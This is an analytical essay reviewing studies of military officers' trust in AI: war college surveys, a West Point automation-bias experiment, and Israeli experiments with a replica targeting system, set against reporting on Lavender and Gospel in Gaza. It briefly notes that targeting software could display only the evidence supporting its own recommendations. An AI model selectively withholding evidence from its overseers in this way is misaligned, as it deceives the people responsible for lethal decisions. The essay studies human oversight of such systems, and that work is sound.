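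These ratings also may not measure trust. Lushenko defines trust in terms of expected performance and distinguishes it from a view about legitimacy or rightful conduct. But officers had already read in each description how precise the technology was and what it had achieved. An officer who gives a low rating to a precise, effective system that kills hundreds of civilians may have no doubts about its performance but think the army shouldn't use it. Other officers may have taken the deaths as a sign that the system was faulty. A single question about trust can't distinguish between these reasons.

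The random combinations add to the problem because they could pair a communications relay with hundreds of civilian casualties, and the average for the highest toll includes any such cases. Lushenko admits that some descriptions look unrealistic but argues that they resemble the uncertainty of military planning. That isn't a very good defence, because even a planner who is short of information knows that a radio relay rarely kills hundreds of people. An officer who reads that one did may reasonably conclude that something has gone badly wrong.

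### Regulation and the features that made no difference

International regulation raised trust by 0.09 compared with no regulation. Trust averaged 0.66 for systems under American regulation and 0.67 for those under international regulation, a difference that was not statistically significant, although Lushenko emphasises the international part. Officers seem to have wanted some regulation and cared little about who wrote it. By contrast, regulation made no difference to the American public in the earlier "trust paradox" experiment.

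Lushenko suggests that officers may value broad regulation partly because it spreads the blame for unintended harm, especially civilian casualties. If he is right, part of its appeal is that it weakens the individual responsibility that human oversight is meant to preserve. He also found that officers who favoured congressional approval for AI trusted it more (+0.14). That result passed only the loose test, and since he did not assign the view at random, it doesn't show that a vote in Congress would change anyone's trust.

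He recommends that leaders explain how American policy on autonomous systems compares with international law, because this could increase trust. That would be useful if the rules require testing that makes systems more reliable. But regulation raised ratings almost as much as maximum precision did, so a rule that only required paperwork might make officers trust a system more without making it more accurate.

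Two of Lushenko's nine predictions failed. He had expected officers to trust ground systems most, because ground combat is the most vivid kind, and to trust a technology more if an adversary also had it. Neither the platform nor the other country, which the computer assigned at random, made a clear difference. Each country appeared in only about 130 to 150 ratings, however, so the experiment could have missed a small effect. Some officers wrote that they felt less confident when an adversary used the technology, and one pointed out that China might also have developed ways to counter it. By contrast, in the survey of four kinds of warfare, officers who thought foreign competition forced America to adopt AI had trusted it more.

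### A battlefield scenario and a strategic conclusion

The officers read about an army technology with a platform, a purpose such as strikes, and a death count. The scenario did not describe AI advising a president on whether to fight, which war aims to choose or when to make peace. The journal article still presents all these results as evidence about trust in AI for "strategic-level decision-making". Lushenko's own Modern War Institute article describes the same survey as a study of trust in machines "on the battlefield", which is much closer to what the officers were asked to imagine.

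Lushenko argues that the results are "scalable", meaning that officers' attitudes probably carry over from tactics to campaigns and strategy. Senior officers have to turn individual fights into campaigns that serve a strategic aim such as deterrence, so they may judge AI by the same considerations at all three levels. He also notes that ground forces are decisive in a large war, so the army's technology affects the strategic outcome.

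The argument about ground forces doesn't help much, because a rifle can also affect the outcome of a war without giving strategic advice. The idea of common considerations is more plausible, since officers could trust strategic AI less overall and still want the same things from it, such as human control and fewer errors. But the article cites research showing that military personnel distinguish between AI on the battlefield and AI in the war room. In the survey of four kinds of warfare, both significant falls in trust were also for strategic uses, while officers gave their highest support to a tactical use.

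The argument also requires each feature to have an equivalent at the strategic level, and several do not. Human control has one, since a cabinet can keep the decision or hand it over. Precision is harder to carry over, because a tester can count how often a drone misidentifies a vehicle, but nobody can measure how precise a recommendation to blockade a port is. Civilian casualties would depend on the whole course of the war and on the enemy's choices, so officers could not easily attribute them to the software. It would therefore be a mistake to add these results to the evidence on mosaic warfare in Lushenko's sense, except perhaps for the general preference for mixed control.

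Lushenko invites researchers who doubt that the results carry over to repeat the survey with scenarios about deterrence or ending a war. A good version would also need different features, such as whether the software recommends a ceasefire or a first strike, whether it offers alternatives, whether it states its uncertainty, and whether independent experts have reviewed its assumptions. Officers could then rate the kind of advice the article is about.

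### British officers and the American public

Lushenko suggests the results may also hold in other countries. He cites a study by Miron, Sattler and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Human Augmentation in the Defence Sphere*, which he says shows senior British officers using largely the same factors to judge AI at all three levels of war. The study was about human augmentation, the use of science or technology to raise a person's physical or mental performance above the normal range. The researchers held nine focus groups and surveyed 43 serving military personnel online. They asked how important and appropriate nine ethical principles were, including informed consent, privacy, human dignity and international law.

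Both groups considered international law, but asking whether a soldier should consent to an enhancement is very different from asking whether a commander should trust a machine's plan. Miron and colleagues also asked for views on principles they had already chosen, so their results can't show which features of an AI system would change an officer's trust. The Finnish surveys in *Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence* are a better comparison because they at least concerned AI.

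*Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* reports an experiment on civilians in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. People in all four countries reacted similarly to information about the risk of hitting the wrong target, and the identity of the enemy had no significant effect. These results fit the officers' concern for precision, but they don't show what officers in those countries think.

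*The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) presents the most serious challenge to the result on autonomy. In three survey experiments on a representative sample of the American public, the researchers varied how much control a human or a machine had. They measured trust in the system's reliability separately from interpersonal trust, the kind people place in one another. Autonomy had little effect on trust in reliability, but interpersonal trust fell as autonomy increased.

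Officers may differ from the public because many have worked with drones and know how they fail. But the two studies may also agree, since Lushenko asked one question about trust and officers could have answered it with either kind of trust in mind. If they thought as the public did, the drop of 0.09 for full autonomy would mostly reflect the absence of a person to rely on, and more accurate software would do little to reverse it. The officer who wanted very high precision from strike systems also mentioned the lack of "a human to hold accountable", which suggests that both concerns were present.

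Zwald and colleagues also asked about mistakes that killed civilians. People blamed the drone's operator less when the system was more autonomous. That is fair if the operator could not have prevented the deaths, but it doesn't settle who should be held responsible. An officer who expects to be held responsible has a reason to distrust an autonomous system even if it rarely makes mistakes. A survey that asked officers separately about reliability, interpersonal trust and blame could show how much of their distrust comes from expecting blame.

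## West Point cadets and wrong advice in an aircraft identification test

Lushenko's surveys recorded how much officers said they would trust a system, but not whether they would notice its mistakes. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested this on 236 West Point cadets, who identified aircraft with the help of advice that was wrong about half the time. The cadets followed wrong advice from AI less than half as often as civilians of the same age did.

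The researchers think military education may explain the difference. The cadets were also much better at identifying the aircraft, which could explain it too. The study reports that the two groups rejected correct advice equally often, but its published counts don't support that conclusion.

### The nine-country experiment

Horowitz and Kahn first gave the test to civilians in 2022. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) reports the results from 9,000 adults, about 1,000 each in Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew a little about AI to rely on it most. People who know nothing about AI may avoid it, and experts know its limits, but beginners tend to overrate their understanding, which psychologists call the Dunning–Kruger effect.

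Horowitz and Kahn scored each person's background in AI by combining a short quiz with questions about their familiarity and experience with the technology. People with the least background changed their answer after advice from an AI an estimated 20 percent of the time. As background increased, the rate rose to a peak of 25 percent, then fell to 16 percent for those with the most.

This fits the prediction, but changing an answer is not necessarily a mistake, because half of the advice was right. The top of the curve also rests on few people, since only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions correctly. The share of changes that were improvements is a better guide to errors. Among people who had done badly in practice, that share rose from about 50 percent to nearly 70 percent as their background in AI increased.

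### How the test worked

Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by wing taper, wingtip shape and tail shape. They practised on five aircraft with no time limit and found out after each one whether they were right. They then identified ten more, with either seven or ten seconds for each. Five were easier and five harder, some with one of the three features completely hidden.

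After each answer, participants usually received advice from a "team member", either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. They read that this source was either extensively tested and trained for the task or still undergoing testing and training. They could then keep their answer or change it. In about one round in nine, they received no advice and their first answer was final.

The source, its description and whether its advice was correct all varied at random. Advice from a "well-tested" source was therefore no more accurate than advice from one still in testing.

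Kahn and colleagues recruited the cadets in May 2025 from a compulsory course in international relations. The course director emailed 529 cadets and offered a bonus worth 0.1 percent of the course marks, and 45 percent completed the test. The researchers compared the cadets with the 702 people from the nine-country experiment who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The average age in both groups was about 22, but 72 percent of the cadets were men, compared with 43 percent of the civilians.

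The researchers had reasons to expect either result. Officers who feel pressure to decide quickly and lack technical training might rely on AI too much. But West Point teaches all its cadets about AI, and they expect to use it in combat.

### How often wrong advice misled people

Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias using only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. They counted changing to a wrong answer on the AI's advice as automation bias, and rejecting correct advice as algorithm aversion.

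| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Automation bias | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Algorithm aversion | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

The difference in automation bias is statistically significant, but both percentages understate how often wrong advice misled people, because the totals of 516 and 1,592 appear to include rounds in which the AI was right. Each of the 236 cadets had five easier rounds, and four of the nine equally likely conditions involved AI, so the expected number of easier rounds with AI advice is 236 × 5 × 4/9, or about 524. The same calculation for the civilians gives 1,560. Both figures are close to the published totals.

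Only wrong advice can cause this kind of error. If half of the advice was wrong, the cadets received wrong advice about 258 times and followed it 20 times, a rate of 8 percent. The civilians received it about 796 times and followed it 143 times, a rate of 18 percent. These rates are calculated from the published counts. The researchers' statistical model, which covers only rounds with wrong advice, gives similar estimates of 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians.

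### The figure for algorithm aversion

Applying the same correction to algorithm aversion gives an implausible result. The cadets would have rejected correct advice in 229 of about 258 rounds (89 percent), and the civilians in 718 of about 796 (90 percent). If each rejection meant keeping a wrong first answer, both groups must have been wrong at first about nine times out of ten. Guessing between the two possible answers would have been wrong only about half the time.

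The count probably includes people who were right at first, received advice that agreed with them, and sensibly kept their answer. Advice could agree with a first answer, as in the sample screen in the paper's appendix, where an analyst calls an aircraft friendly after the participant has already done so. Kahn and colleagues define following advice as changing an answer to match it, so participants whose answers already matched the advice could not count as following it.

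Their paper doesn't report how many first answers were right in these rounds, so nobody can work out the true rate of aversion from it. The table below shows what the rates would be under two assumptions about those first answers, provided that people always kept a right answer when the advice confirmed it.

| First answers that were right | Group | Right at first, misled by wrong advice | Wrong at first, rejected correct advice |
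|---|---|---|---|
| 77%, as in practice | Cadets | 10% | 51% |
| 52%, as in practice | Civilians | 35% | 80% |
| 70% | Cadets | 11% | 63% |
| 70% | Civilians | 26% | 67% |

The cadets were much less averse to correct advice than the civilians if each group was as accurate in the test as in practice, but the two groups were about equally averse if both were right 70 percent of the time. The civilians probably did better in the test than in practice, because if they were still right only 52 percent of the time, they must have followed wrong advice more readily than correct advice.

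Kahn and colleagues had predicted that cadets would show less algorithm aversion, and they treat the similar percentages as evidence against this. They also conclude that aversion was more common than automation bias in both groups. Neither conclusion follows from these counts. The researchers acknowledge that some people may have kept their answers because they were confident rather than because they distrusted the AI, but this caveat doesn't address the people who already agreed with the AI.

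The counts also roughly show whether the advice helped. If half of the advice was right, the cadets used it to correct about 29 answers and were misled 20 times. Under the same assumption, the civilians corrected about 78 answers and were misled 143 times, so the advice made them less accurate overall. The cadets' small gain is uncertain, because the number of rounds with correct advice could easily have been 20 more or fewer than half.

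### Whether people were told that the source was well tested

Kahn and colleagues report that cadets changed their answer 8.5 percent of the time when the source was described as well tested and 4.6 percent when it was described as still in testing. The rates were similar for advice from AI (6.5 percent) and from a human (6.1 percent). The description of testing made little difference to the civilians, who changed their answer 11.7 and 11.4 percent of the time.

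These rates may cover only some of the changes, because the paper's summary tables give overall rates about twice as high, at 14 percent for cadets and 23 percent for civilians. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. Cadets have the lower rate in both sets of figures.

Relying more on a well-tested system makes sense outside the laboratory. Calibrated trust requires people to respond to evidence of reliability, as the cadets did. But in this experiment the description did not indicate how accurate the advice was, so being guided by the description did not make cadets more accurate. An officer might respond the same way to a vendor's unsupported claim that a product has been extensively tested.

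Even an officer who accurately knows a system's overall reliability doesn't know which of its recommendations are wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which people received increasingly detailed AI advice. The share of decisions in which they correctly followed or overrode the AI rose from 61.8 to 66.9 percent. This happened because they followed the AI more often, and they got no better at telling correct advice from wrong advice. About two-thirds of their overrides rejected correct advice.

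Warnings about individual cases may help more. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial with 72 doctors who had training in AI. They diagnosed six fictional patients and could consult ChatGPT, whose advice contained serious errors in three of the cases. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a colour-coded accuracy rating for each answer, based on assessments by three other AI models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others. Because they saw both kinds of information, the trial can't show which one helped.

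### Skill, effort and the three-year gap

The cadets may have been better at the task. They got 77 percent of the practice aircraft right, while the civilians got 52 percent, barely better than guessing. Practice had no time limit and the aircraft were fully visible, so many of the civilians probably either misunderstood the task or didn't try very hard. A person who is guessing has a good reason to take advice from anyone who might know better.

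Results from the nine-country experiment support this explanation. People who identified every practice aircraft correctly changed their answer after AI advice 18 percent of the time, compared with more than 25 percent for those who got none right. The best performers also changed their answer more often when the AI was described as well tested than when it was described as still in testing (20 percent against 16 percent). The worst performers did not. Skilled civilians, most of whom had presumably never attended a military academy, therefore responded to AI advice much as the cadets did.

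Kahn and colleagues tried to rule out skill as the explanation by adjusting for practice scores, along with age, sex, background in AI and attitudes to it. After adjustment, the cadets' odds of following wrong advice were still about 60 percent lower than the civilians' (plausible range about 20 to 80 percent lower). Practice scores did not predict who would be misled. But five untimed practice rounds are a rough measure of skill, so the adjustment may have removed only part of its effect.

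Wrong advice can only mislead someone whose first answer is right. Cadets probably gave more right answers at first, so they also had more chances to be misled, which makes their low error rate more impressive.

Studies of other professions suggest that expertise reduces automation bias without eliminating it. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors followed wrong AI suggestions about tutoring less often than people recruited online did, although not in every version of the test. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with help from a simulated AI. When its suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from about 80 to 20 percent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82 to 46 percent among very experienced ones.

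Another problem is that the civilians took their test in 2022, three years before the cadets and before most people had used a chatbot. Kahn and colleagues argue that the comparison is still fair because the aircraft task doesn't depend on knowledge of technology and the average person's understanding of AI has probably changed little. But they accept that greater exposure to AI since 2022 explains some of the cadets' higher scores for AI background.

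On a scale from 0 to 1, those scores averaged 0.41 for the cadets and 0.25 for the civilians. In the nine-country experiment, people changed their answers most when they scored a little above 0.2. Young civilians tested in 2025 might also have moved past that peak without any military education. Testing a new civilian sample at the same time as the cadets would have avoided this problem.

### The evidence that training helps

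West Point made "The Human and the Machine" its academic theme for 2024–25 and teaches cadets to match their confidence in a system to its accuracy. The cadets' views are consistent with that aim. Their average score for trust in AI was almost the same as the civilians' (0.61 and 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1), but wrong advice misled them much less often.

Cadets and civilians differed more on individual questions. Kahn and colleagues subtracted the percentage who disagreed with each statement from the percentage who agreed. By this measure, cadets agreed more than civilians that AI has many beneficial applications (+88 versus +73) but were more doubtful that it is more accurate than humans (−7 versus +27).

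Such doubts can help people find errors. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), 2,784 people checked AI-generated suggestions while extracting emissions data from company reports. Those who were sceptical of AI caught more of its errors, and attitudes to AI predicted performance better than any demographic factor. In the West Point study, however, neither attitudes to AI nor background in it predicted who would follow wrong advice. The study doesn't show how West Point's teaching might have protected the cadets.

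The study does not show that West Point's teaching about AI had any effect. All the cadets attended West Point, and none of the researchers' comparisons separates the effect of this teaching from that of the admissions process, other military training or the kind of person who applies. Defense One's headline, *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026), therefore overstates the finding. Researchers could test the effect directly by teaching a randomly chosen half of the cadets about automation bias, then giving everyone the aircraft task. They could also test each year's cadets on arrival and again before graduation.

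Training doesn't fully protect people from wrong AI advice. NEJM Clinician summarises a trial in which 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI could consult ChatGPT about fictional patients. Those whose version contained deliberate errors made significantly worse diagnoses than the others. The trial had no untrained doctors to compare them with, so the course may still have reduced the harm.

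Evidence is also mixed on other ways to help people rely on AI appropriately. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, notes that explanations help people understand a system's advice but have often made them rely on it too much.

### Cadets and serving officers

Kahn and colleagues describe their results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. *Leading the Convoy* describes an earlier, related experiment in which 29 members of US special operations forces and 126 students chose routes for a convoy when a human adviser and an automated tool disagreed. The West Point study has a much larger military sample and directly measures how often people followed wrong advice.

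The cadets had not yet served as officers. A major on a headquarters staff has more experience, but may also be tired, responsible for people's lives and under orders to work faster. Any of these could change how often the major accepts wrong advice. Michael Horowitz, one of the researchers and a former Pentagon official, told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". The researchers want to repeat the test with sergeants, mid-career and senior officers, and members of the other services.

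The test probably made automation bias less likely by asking cadets for a first answer before showing them any advice. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* reports this effect among trainee teachers. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's department of biomedical informatics, describes similar research in which even doctors deferred more to AI when they saw its answer first. Targeting software that presents an officer with a finished list of targets also shows the AI's answer first, which is the riskier order. Armed forces could change that by having an analyst assess some targets before seeing the software's recommendation, although this would take time.

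Participants also had little chance to become complacent. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more of these errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. The radiologists saw ten correct suggestions before the first wrong one. An officer who has seen a system get hundreds of targets right may check the next one less carefully than a cadet taking advice from an unfamiliar source.

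The study didn't test whether people miss a threat because the machine fails to flag it. Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong Will Our Leaders Know* warns that leaders may fail to act when a system makes no recommendation. Testing this would require a different task, such as watching a radar screen where software highlights most hostile aircraft but misses a few. An officer who is good at rejecting false alarms might still overlook an aircraft the software didn't mark.

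In the easier rounds, participants could also check the AI's advice by comparing the aircraft with a guide. Commanders have no such guide for a campaign plan. Their situation is closer to the harder rounds, in which one feature was completely hidden, but the analysis of automation bias excluded those rounds because participants couldn't verify the advice. The results therefore apply better to an operator identifying aircraft than to a general choosing between courses of action.

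Finally, an organisation can cause the same errors even when its officers have good judgement. Kahn and colleagues point out that standing procedures might require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy justifies. An officer who followed such a procedure would accept wrong advice out of obedience, and training them to be more sceptical would not fix the procedure. No procedure or superior required the cadets to accept the advice. The experiment in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) came closer to real targeting, giving 2,015 Israeli military personnel a replica of a system used in war.

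## Israeli personnel and a replica of a targeting system

Journalists have reported that Israeli officers in Gaza spent about 20 seconds on each person an AI system had marked before authorising a bombing. In a study that gave Israeli military personnel a replica of a targeting system, however, participants were less willing to approve a strike if the intelligence came from software than if it came from human officers. The two accounts can both be true, because officers in a war have less freedom to act on their doubts than participants in a study.

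### What Gospel and Lavender recommended

Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, recommends buildings and other physical objects that may have a military use as targets. The Israeli military first used it in an operation in 2021. A Washington Post investigation, reprinted in the NZ Herald, describes software that runs hundreds of predictive algorithms over intercepted communications, satellite footage and social networks. For example, it can find tiny changes in years of satellite pictures of a field that suggest Hamas has buried a rocket launcher there. A former military leader who worked on the systems said this took 30 minutes instead of a week. An analyst vets each recommendation, and a senior officer adds those that pass to a bank of targets.

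Fortune (2024) reported that Lavender scored Palestinians from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants and listed as many as 37,000. The account came from *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 and Local Call that relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. In the passage that Longreads (2024) reproduced, Abraham writes that early in the war the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the intelligence behind them. One source described spending about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure the target was male. Officers did this knowing that the system made "errors" in about 10 percent of cases.

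According to Ynetnews, the 10 percent figure came from the intelligence unit itself, which checked a random sample of Lavender's predictions, judged 90 percent accurate, and approved the system for extensive use. If one in ten people on a list of 37,000 was there by mistake, the list contained about 3,700 errors. The Lieber Institute at West Point similarly concludes that Lavender may have misidentified thousands of civilians. The figure can't mean that Lavender was right about 90 percent of everyone in Gaza, because wrongly marking 10 percent of a million adults who weren't militants would have produced 100,000 names, far more than the whole list.

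An average error rate also hides differences between high and low scores. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, explains that the danger to civilians depends on how high a score the military requires before it treats someone as a target. Suppose the 20,000 people with the highest scores included 1,000 errors. For the overall error rate to be 10 percent, the other 17,000 would have to include 2,700 errors, or nearly one in six. An army that lowers the threshold to get more targets adds the people whose classification is least certain.

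A 20-second check of a target's sex would catch few of these errors. It could reveal that the software had marked a woman, but not that it had marked a man with only a loose connection to a militant group, which Abraham says happened occasionally. Checking 37,000 names for 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts. Spending half an hour on each name would take more than 2,300 shifts.

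### The Israeli military's reply

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejects this account. In an article updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) describes Lavender as a database that organises existing intelligence about members of armed groups. The IDF says its procedures require an analyst to examine each suggestion independently, an intelligence officer to approve the target, and an operational commander to decide on the strike after a separate estimate of civilian harm. They do not allow either Lavender or Gospel to be the sole basis for identifying a target, however accurate the system is.

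UPI (2024) questioned one part of this defence, a military spokesman's statement that Lavender was not a list of operatives eligible for attack. Israel claims the right to attack any Hamas target, so a database of suspected members would work as a list of potential targets.

Tal Mimran, an Israeli legal scholar who has taken part in target deliberations, told SIGNAL Media that a team of experts weighs the intelligence, risks and legality of each attack, and that commanders may disregard Gospel's recommendations. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) reports that Mimran and Gal Dahan consider the tools only "a very preliminary" part of the process. The think tank RUSI, in *Israel's Targeting AI*, also doubted that even the Israeli military had an AI sophisticated enough to create targets largely by itself. The military's stated goal was a "complete match" between Gospel's recommendations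 and those of a human analyst. Such a match is a good safeguard only if the analyst decides before seeing Gospel's recommendation.

The dispute returned in September 2026 with *NAZA*, a documentary by Abraham and Rachel Szor named after the Hebrew military acronym for collateral damage. Tech Times UK's *New Venice Documentary 'NAZA' Exposes Israel's Targeting Systems in Gaza* (2026) reported that the film used testimony from 24 anonymous military and intelligence personnel. That is four times as many sources as in Abraham's original 2024 investigation, but because he worked on both, the film does not independently confirm the investigation.

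The Jerusalem Post's *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI* responded that trained air force and legal staff take part in targeting decisions, and that the air force had sometimes diverted missiles in flight when civilians appeared. The military acknowledged to the newspaper that people make more mistakes when they have less time, as in a chaotic hostage rescue in June 2024. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel's AI in Gaza, unpacking the claims of NAZA documentary* pointed out that, according to Abraham's own 2024 report, a strike was still "subject to an examination of collateral damage" after the check on Lavender's output.

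The whole process therefore always took longer than 20 seconds, but the later steps did not check whether the target was a militant. A lawyer who weighs the expected civilian deaths against the value of killing a militant usually has to assume that the man is one. If Lavender was wrong about him, the strike had no military value, yet a careful calculation could still justify it.

The military's article describes what its rules require, while the officers describe what they say they did. Both accounts could be accurate if officers ignored the rules or superiors relaxed them. Records of how long analysts spent on each target and how many targets they rejected would help to resolve the discrepancy, but the military's article includes no such figures. Fortune could not verify the anonymous accounts. However long they spent, analysts also needed good data to check targets against, and Human Rights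 Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the Israeli military used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

### Two experiments with a replica

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel that tested whether such software makes them more deferential. The researchers presented simulated strikes through a replica of a real targeting system's interface and functions. According to the University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, they began by asking whether participants would defer more to AI because it seems objective and efficient, or less because they worried about its limits and about who would answer for its mistakes.

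In both experiments, participants received intelligence from either the AI system or human analysts and decided whether to approve the strike. The expected collateral damage also varied. The second experiment added three pieces of source data to each scenario, according to a reader's notes on the paper, posted at Schneier on Security.

Shereshevsky (2026) reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve strikes recommended by human intelligence officers than those recommended by the targeting system. The gap was widest when collateral damage was high, and it disappeared when participants had more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

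Shereshevsky gives the direction of these differences but not their size, and a statistically significant difference in a sample this large need not be big. If half of the participants took part in each experiment and half of those saw the AI version, each group had about 500 people. With one yes-or-no decision per person and approval rates near 50 percent, a gap of about six percentage points would have been statistically significant. The "eliminated" gap in the second experiment could therefore still have been a few points wide. The paper's abstract says only that explanations reduced the aversion.

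The number of civilians at risk might matter because an officer who approves a strike on a human analyst's recommendation shares the responsibility with someone who can be questioned. Sharing it is more valuable when 20 civilians may die than when none will. Some of the American war college officers gave a similar reason for distrusting autonomous strikes. Officers may also have assumed that a human analyst knows more about who lives in a building.

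Assuming the two sources were equally reliable, preferring the human one was a mistake, known as algorithm aversion. In real operations, the human analyst might be more reliable, and an officer would then be right to trust the software less.

The result is also weaker evidence about automation bias than it first appears. Suppose that 100 officers each consider a strike that they ought to reject, and 70 approve it on a human analyst's advice but 60 on an AI system's. They clearly prefer the human, but 60 of them have still followed a machine's bad advice. That meets the definition of automation bias used for the West Point cadets, in a test where each aircraft had a right answer. Measuring how often officers are misled requires scenarios with known errors, because comparing approval rates shows only which source they prefer.

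Even so, the experiments are strong evidence against the assumption that military people automatically defer to AI because it seems objective, since the participants had every opportunity to defer. The result fits what Dobos and colleagues found among Australian trainee officers.

### Better judgement or more approval

In its abstract, *Black Box Warfare* calls the added information "explainable AI" and concludes that it "promotes more thoughtful evaluations" of the software's recommendations. This is plausible, because an officer who sees only a recommendation has to judge it by its source. If the officer also sees evidence such as an intercepted call and a photograph, the source matters less, and the gap between human and machine should shrink.

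But a smaller gap doesn't show that the decisions were better. The invented figures below describe 200 strikes proposed by AI, 100 of them justified and 100 not.

| | Justified strikes approved | Unjustified strikes approved | All approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No source data shown | 60 | 30 | 90 |
| Source data improves judgement | 75 | 15 | 90 |
| Source data only raises acceptance | 70 | 40 | 110 |

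In the second row, the officers wrongly approve half as many strikes, but their overall approval rate doesn't change. In the third, they approve more strikes, both justified and unjustified. If they had approved 110 of the same strikes when human analysts proposed them, the approvals in the third row would close the gap completely, but the officers would also have approved ten more unjustified attacks.

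The gap could also close because officers approve fewer strikes recommended by human analysts, if they see the supporting evidence and find it thinner than they expected. That would improve oversight without increasing trust in the AI. Researchers could distinguish this from greater acceptance of AI by comparing approval rates for each source separately, with and without the evidence, but they still wouldn't know whether officers approved the right strikes.

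To test whether the information improves judgement, the researchers would need to include explanations that expose a mistake. One of the three pieces of data might show that the target's phone had last been at the address two weeks earlier, or that a family had since moved in. If the information improves judgement, approval should fall in these cases and rise where the evidence is strong. If people mainly find detail reassuring, approval will rise in both kinds of case.

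An explanation that shows three pieces of source data gives the officer evidence about the target, but it doesn't reveal how the software weighed that evidence or what it left out. Another commenter at Schneier on Security objected that an analyst who can see some of the inputs cannot tell whether the system has withheld others. A program that always displays the three facts that most support its recommendation will look convincing even when it is wrong. An interface that had to display the strongest evidence against its recommendation would give the officer more information for judging it.

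Earlier research on AI explanations in general found that they often made people rely on AI too much, but *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) reports that they can have the opposite effect. An explanation is more likely to help if checking it takes less effort than checking the recommendation from scratch. A dated photograph of a building is therefore more likely to help an officer than a confidence score of 87, which the officer can only believe or not.

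### Why officers might hesitate in a study and approve in a war

Supervisors can decide how much a military relies on software before any officer sees a recommendation. If Ynetnews is right, Israeli intelligence decided that 90 percent accuracy was good enough and then told its staff to use Lavender widely. An analyst who spent 20 seconds on each name may have doubted many of them but followed a policy that accepted one error in ten, so the quick reviews may not be evidence that analysts trusted the software. In the experiments, by contrast, participants decided for themselves how much to rely on the AI.

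Orders could also have taken away the choice that made participants most hesitant, which was whether to accept civilian deaths. SiliconANGLE reported in 2024 that one source had told the Guardian of having permission to kill 15 to 20 civilians in an attack on a low-ranking militant. Someone with that permission no longer has to decide whether that many deaths are acceptable. The Israeli military disputes that its limits on civilian deaths worked this way, and has told The Jerusalem Post that they never meant automatic approval. Its published rules also require an individual assessment for every strike.

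Time pressure is better documented than the length of the reviews. The Israeli military said it had attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war, an average of almost 430 a day. In testimony that Ynetnews relayed from other outlets, one intelligence officer described constant pressure to provide more targets. RUSI attributes the reported reviews of under a minute to automation bias, pressure for quantity and tired analysts. If that is right, the experiments cast doubt mainly on the role of automation bias, and the pressure and fatigue could still help explain the short reviews.

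Repetition changes how people feel about a decision as well as how carefully they make it. The officers in *NAZA* worked far from the places they helped to bomb. Goodfriend (2026), in *"NAZA" and Israel's History of Automated Warfare*, quotes one who called the work "fun" and another who compared it to a video game. Goodfriend argues that operations that had once caused an outcry became acceptable through routine, and recalls that 27 Israeli pilots refused to take part in such operations after a one-ton bomb killed a Hamas leader and 14 other people in 2002. A participant considering a few simulated strikes has no time to get used to them.

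Anger probably mattered too, but it explains less than the other pressures. According to the reader's notes at Schneier on Security, approval in the experiments was higher among men, political conservatives and participants who felt more vengeful towards the adversary. Officers in the weeks after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 may well have felt more vengeful than people taking a survey. If anger raises approval of human and AI recommendations equally, it could lead to many more strikes without increasing deference to AI.

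Participants also knew that researchers were watching. A commenter on the same site wondered whether this made them more careful, since the paper cites the reports of 20-second approvals. The researchers designed the study after the first reports about AI targeting in Gaza, so some participants may have wanted to show that they didn't approve AI recommendations automatically. This would lower approval of those recommendations in particular, which is the pattern the researchers found. The researchers could reduce the problem by comparing approvals in the study with anonymous records from real operations, if the military released them.

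Nobody has tested these explanations against each other, so they remain possibilities. An experiment could give some participants a quota, a time limit or a superior's standing approval, and others none of these. If participants rejected AI recommendations with no quota or time limit but accepted them under a quota, the wartime reports would be much easier to believe.

### Lower approval rates and more strikes

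Even officers who are sceptical of AI may approve far more strikes once they have it. Shereshevsky gives an example in which human analysts find 100 legitimate targets in a year and an AI system finds 50 a day. If officers approved 90 percent of the analysts' targets and only 45 percent of the AI's, they would approve 90 strikes a year with analysts and more than 8,200 with AI, about 91 times as many.

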